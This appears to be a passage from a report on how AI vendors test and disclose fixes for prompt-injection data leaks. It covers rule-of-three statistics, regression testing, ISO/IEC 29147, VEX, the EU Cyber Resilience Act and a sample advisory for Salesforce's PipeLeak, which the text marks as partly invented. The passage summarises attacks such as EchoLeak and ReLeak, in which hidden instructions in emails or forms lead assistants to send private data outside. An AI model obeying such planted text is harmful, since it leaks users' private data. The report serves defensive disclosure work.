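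To check a fix to an assistant, a tester can change one step of the attack at a time. For example, the tester could put the same instruction in a shared document instead of an email, or send the data out through a link written another way. Testing every valid way to write a link would have caught the gap in Copilot's filter that EchoLeak used. Testers should also test the vendor's related products, as Varonis did when it found SearchLeak.

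The vendor should publish what kinds of variation it tried and how much effort it spent, because "we tested variants" could mean five attempts or fifty thousand. A thorough search delays the patch, but CERT/CC prefers a later, well-tested patch to a premature one that causes more problems. The vendor can switch off the affected feature in the meantime, as Superhuman did.

### What 300 clean trials show

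Suppose an attack fails in all n trials. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability of success p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 300 clean trials still allow a rate of 1 percent, and a vendor that wants to claim a rate below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000.

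Vendors can easily overstate n, the number of independent trials. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded, so the rule of three (3/n) would put the success rate below 0.27 percent. But the test consisted of ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective n is closer to 110, and the limit rises to about 2.7 percent.

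More seriously, an adaptive attacker breaks the rule's main assumption. The rule lets a tester generalise from past trials to future ones only if both come from the same source, as when an inspector draws light bulbs at random from one batch. An attacker writes new emails instead of drawing at random from the tester's collection, learns from each failure and keeps whatever comes closest to working, so p rises as they go.

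The estimate can be far off. A vendor testing some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke could, with some luck, have run 300 ready-made attacks without a single success and published an upper limit of 1 percent on the success rate. That limit would have been correct for those attacks, but it would not have helped predict what a determined attacker could do.

A tester can partly repair this by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. Suppose ten independent teams each spend a week attacking the product with full knowledge of its defences, and none gets in. The approximation 3/n is too rough for n = 10, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 percent, so up to about a quarter of similar teams might still succeed. Getting the limit down to 1 percent would take 300 teams, which no vendor will pay for. Strong claims about determined attackers therefore have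 to rest on an argument about the code around the model.

### Checks on the code around the model

To test a channel claim, the vendor can again replace the model with a script, this time one that tries every way of using the channel. Ordinary code usually gives the same result each time, so the vendor can repeat each test less and test more cases instead. Repeated tests on ChatGPT's website, for example, would not have revealed the gaps in the url_safe check in OpenAI's apps.

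The vendor should keep these tests, along with every reported attack, and rerun them as regression tests after each change to the model, a feature or a list of approved sites. Rerunning a reported attack can give a false pass, because a new model may refuse the old wording even if someone has accidentally reopened the channel. The script would still detect the open channel. A new feature needs its own tests, so the vendor can require the feature's developers to list every way it could contact the outside world.

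Outside reviewers can check what the vendor's staff overlook or prefer not to report. With access to the code and configuration, they could have asked why Copilot's approved sites included services that fetch any address on request. They can keep details confidential and still publish what they examined, when they examined it, and which findings the vendor has not resolved. Their independence is limited because the vendor normally pays them and decides what they may see.

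To support an effect claim, reviewers have to trace every route from untrusted text to the effect and show that the enforcing code blocks each one. A clean test is not enough. They can do this by reading the code in an audit or with a formal proof checked by a program such as Lean. A proof covers only a mathematical description of the system, so the vendor should publish the assumptions with it. Others can then compare them with the real product and look for gaps like the side channels in CaMeL.

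A proof or audit lasts longer than a measured rate if it assumes that the model may do anything. It remains valid when the vendor replaces the model, and reviewers need to repeat it only when the enforcing code or its assumptions change.

### Why outsiders can't easily check a server-side fix

Researchers can keep an old version of installed software and compare it with the new one to see which code changed. Outsiders can use only the current version of a hosted assistant, so once Microsoft has changed its servers, they can't run the old Copilot to confirm that the test would have detected the flaw.

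A failed attack can have several explanations. Microsoft may have closed the channel, trained a classifier to recognise the email, replaced the model, or repaired the service for some customers before others. The model may also have behaved differently that time. Even if Microsoft did make a change, it could later undo it without anyone outside the company noticing.

Researchers can sometimes test a channel by itself. Using their own account and invented data, they can directly ask the assistant to open an address on a server they control and see whether a request arrives. But OpenAI's check is designed to allow addresses the user typed, so the request would arrive even if the check worked as intended. If no request arrives, the channel may still be open in another app.

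Background processing is even harder to observe. In ReLeak, Microsoft's servers contacted Cato's server minutes after the chat ended. A tester who stopped watching when the answer appeared would have recorded a clean trial.

Vendors could help by publishing the date of the repair and the component they changed. The CVE Program's rule 5.1.3 already lists dates alongside versions as a way to identify an affected product, and rule 4.5.3.1 recommends updating a record when a fix becomes available. EchoLeak's record could have listed Copilot as affected until a particular day in May 2025, and customers would then have known which logs to search. Vendors could also keep a copy of the vulnerable configuration, without customer data, for outside reviewers to attack before and after the change.

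### What the ISO standards let a vendor say

Existing standards let a vendor say "fixed" on fairly weak evidence. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, defines remediation as a change made to a product or service to "remove or mitigate a vulnerability" (ISO, 2020, European edition). A note lists "patch" and "fix" as other words for remediation. A vendor that makes a leak harder to exploit without stopping it has therefore remediated the vulnerability and can call the change a fix.

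The companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and repair flaws internally. Its British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 30111:2020*, takes its terms from ISO/IEC 29147 and a general vocabulary, so it doesn't tighten the definition. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, is looser still and counts a change to the documentation as remediation.

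CERT/CC, following the US Department of Defense, uses "remediation", like "fix", only when the vulnerability is gone. Salesforce clearly "remediated" PipeLeak by ISO's definition, but by CERT/CC's it did so only if the vulnerability was the unapproved email rather than the agent's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

ISO's definition of a vulnerability covers behaviour that violates "an implicit or explicit security policy", so whether an assistant's obedience to outside text counts depends on the vendor's policy. Obedience is a vulnerability if the policy says outside text must never direct the assistant, but obedience alone is not one if the policy says only that private data must not reach outsiders. A vendor can therefore make a fix look complete by writing a narrow policy, so a notice should state the policy it relies on.

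### The four VEX statuses

VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a format in which a supplier or third party tells customers' software whether a product has a particular vulnerability. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency, allows four statuses:

- "Not affected" means that the vulnerability doesn't affect the product, and the supplier has to explain why.
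- "Affected" means that customers should do something, and the statement has to include a recommended action.
- "Fixed" means that the product contains fixes for the vulnerability.
- "Under investigation" means that nobody has reached a conclusion yet.

Each VEX statement covers one vulnerability, so Copilot can be "fixed" for EchoLeak's CVE number even if a later email attack succeeds. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) cautions that these statements cover known vulnerabilities and that new ones may emerge.

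One accepted reason for "not affected" is that built-in protections already prevent exploitation. CISA requires that attackers cannot subvert these protections, that users cannot configure or disable them, and that they completely prevent exploitation by known attack vectors. A classifier such as XPIA would fail this standard because attackers have bypassed it, and Lockdown Mode on a personal ChatGPT account would fail because the user can turn it off for a chat. A permanent rule in ordinary code might qualify. But because the standard covers only known attacks, meeting it still falls short of an effect claim.

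VEX can record a weakness that remains after a patch. Whoever writes a statement may invent an identifier when no CVE number exists, and may identify a product by a range of dates. For a hosted assistant, one statement could mark the reported leak as fixed from a certain day. A second, with the vendor's own identifier, could mark the assistant as affected by its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and recommend keeping strangers' mail out of its search. NVIDIA's objection to CVE numbers for models would apply to the second statement, since customers' scanning tools would show a warning that never goes away. A vendor could avoid that by putting the explanation in the optional status notes, but fewer people would see it there.

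### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European Union law on the security of hardware and software. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains.

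A manufacturer must report a vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report within a month. Manufacturers do not have to report a leak that only researchers have demonstrated. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, so on the public evidence Microsoft would not have had to report it.

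From December 2027, the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* will require manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. If a model's tendency to follow instructions counted as such a vulnerability, the requirement could keep almost every assistant that reads strangers' text off the European market. Regulators are unlikely to read it that way. The phrase much better fits a specific leak that researchers have reported and can still reproduce, like the Grok leak that Adversa could still reproduce in August 2026.

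A manufacturer probably can't escape the EU Cyber Resilience Act by arguing that a component is hard to change. In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance that addresses complex systems with long development cycles and characteristics that are difficult to modify. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that such systems stay within the Act's scope, but that manufacturers may demonstrate compliance in different ways. The same reasoning would suit a product built around a language model, though Orrick doesn't discuss that case.

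Hosted services are the largest gap in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The Act covers "products with digital elements" and the remote processing they depend on. Remote processing counts only if the manufacturer developed the software, or had it developed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it, as with a phone app that needs a service built by the same company. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, applies to software that customers use purely as an online service, and DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) concludes that such services may fall outside the Act.

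This has odd results for assistants. An assistant that people reach only through a website may be outside the Act, while the servers behind the same company's phone app are probably covered. A flaw on servers that support both could then be subject to the Act only because of the app. GitLab's installable software is a product, and GitLab's AI Gateway probably counts as remote processing. Anthropic's Claude may not, because GitLab did not develop it.

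### A model notice

The table rewrites Salesforce's announcement about PipeLeak in the form this report proposes, to show how a vendor could give more information without making the notice much longer. Salesforce did not write this version. The attack and the new default come from public reports, but the dates, test results and commitments are invented, and it is an assumption that ordinary code enforces the approval step.

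| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| The problem | Text in a public contact form could make an Agentforce agent email customer records to an outsider. |
| Path closed | Since 20 April 2026, agents cannot send an email until a person approves it. Code outside the model enforces this. Approval is on by default, and administrators can turn it off. |
| Claim | Channel claim, for email only, while approval is on. |
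| Residual weakness | Agents may still follow instructions in text written by strangers. This change does not cover other ways of sending data. An employee who approves a malicious email will still send it. |
| Test done | The reported attack failed in 30 of 30 attempts, and the finder confirmed the result. A script that replaced the model tried all six functions that can send email and sent none without approval. |
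| Conditions for reopening | We will reopen this issue if any agent email leaves without approval while the setting is on. We will repeat the tests after each change to the model or the email functions. |
| Action for customers | Leave approval on. Check the agent's sent mail from before 20 April. |

Customers who had read such a notice would have known in April that it did not cover web addresses. When Zenity published SalesBleed in September, nobody would have had to ask whether the email repair had failed. If an email were sent without approval, CVE rule 4.2.8 would let Salesforce use a new CVE number or an existing one, so the reopened notice should link to the original either way.

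The format needs no new system, because ISO/IEC 29147 already gives an advisory separate places for the description, the remediation and the revision history. Linux has published similar information about processor flaws for years, including which defence is active.

### Whether candour helps attackers

A vendor may reasonably object that the notice shows attackers where to look. Attackers who read that a repair covers only email may try something else, and Radware's ZombieAgent attack worked without breaking the rule that OpenAI had added after ShadowLeak.

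But Radware learned what ChatGPT would refuse by testing the product, without a detailed notice from OpenAI, and any attacker with an account could do the same. Microsoft disclosed almost nothing about its Copilot repairs, and researchers still found new leaks. Microsoft, OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have also publicly described the general weakness.

Withholding details of a fix gives some protection in a hosted service, because attackers can't compare the old version with the new one to find the change. A vendor should therefore withhold a filter's exact patterns and any specific route it knows is open. It can also delay the notice until it has checked related products. If Microsoft had published Reprompt's entry point in detail before checking business Copilot, it could have given attackers the first step of SearchLeak.

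The model notice stays within these limits because it names a closed path and describes the rest only in general terms. Nobody appears to have measured whether such notices lead to more attacks. The likely harm seems small compared with the benefit to customers, who otherwise can't tell which protection they rely on.

### Whether customers want a plain yes or no

One-word answers are useful because an administrator with hundreds of vulnerabilities has no time for a seven-part notice about each one, and a patching tool needs a status it can sort. But each question needs its own answer. A vendor can put three answers at the top of the notice, with the evidence below: whether the reported attack still works (no), whether customers have to do anything (yes), and whether another hidden instruction could still cause a leak (yes).

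If every notice ends with the same standard warning that assistants may follow hidden instructions, readers will soon skip it, and it will be as uninformative as GitLab's stock phrase. The vendor has to name the particular product's private data and outgoing channels, which also makes the statement easier to check.

Vendors have a commercial reason to avoid these practices, because a company that publishes its remaining weaknesses may look less safe than a competitor that only writes "fixed". Large customers can change that by asking every supplier for the same information before they buy. BSI lists expressing procurement requirements as one use of ISO/IEC 30111, and the European Union expressly allows buyers to demand more than the Cyber Resilience Act requires. A contract could require the vendor to state its claim, to let the finder retest, and to report every reopened issue within a set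 number of days.
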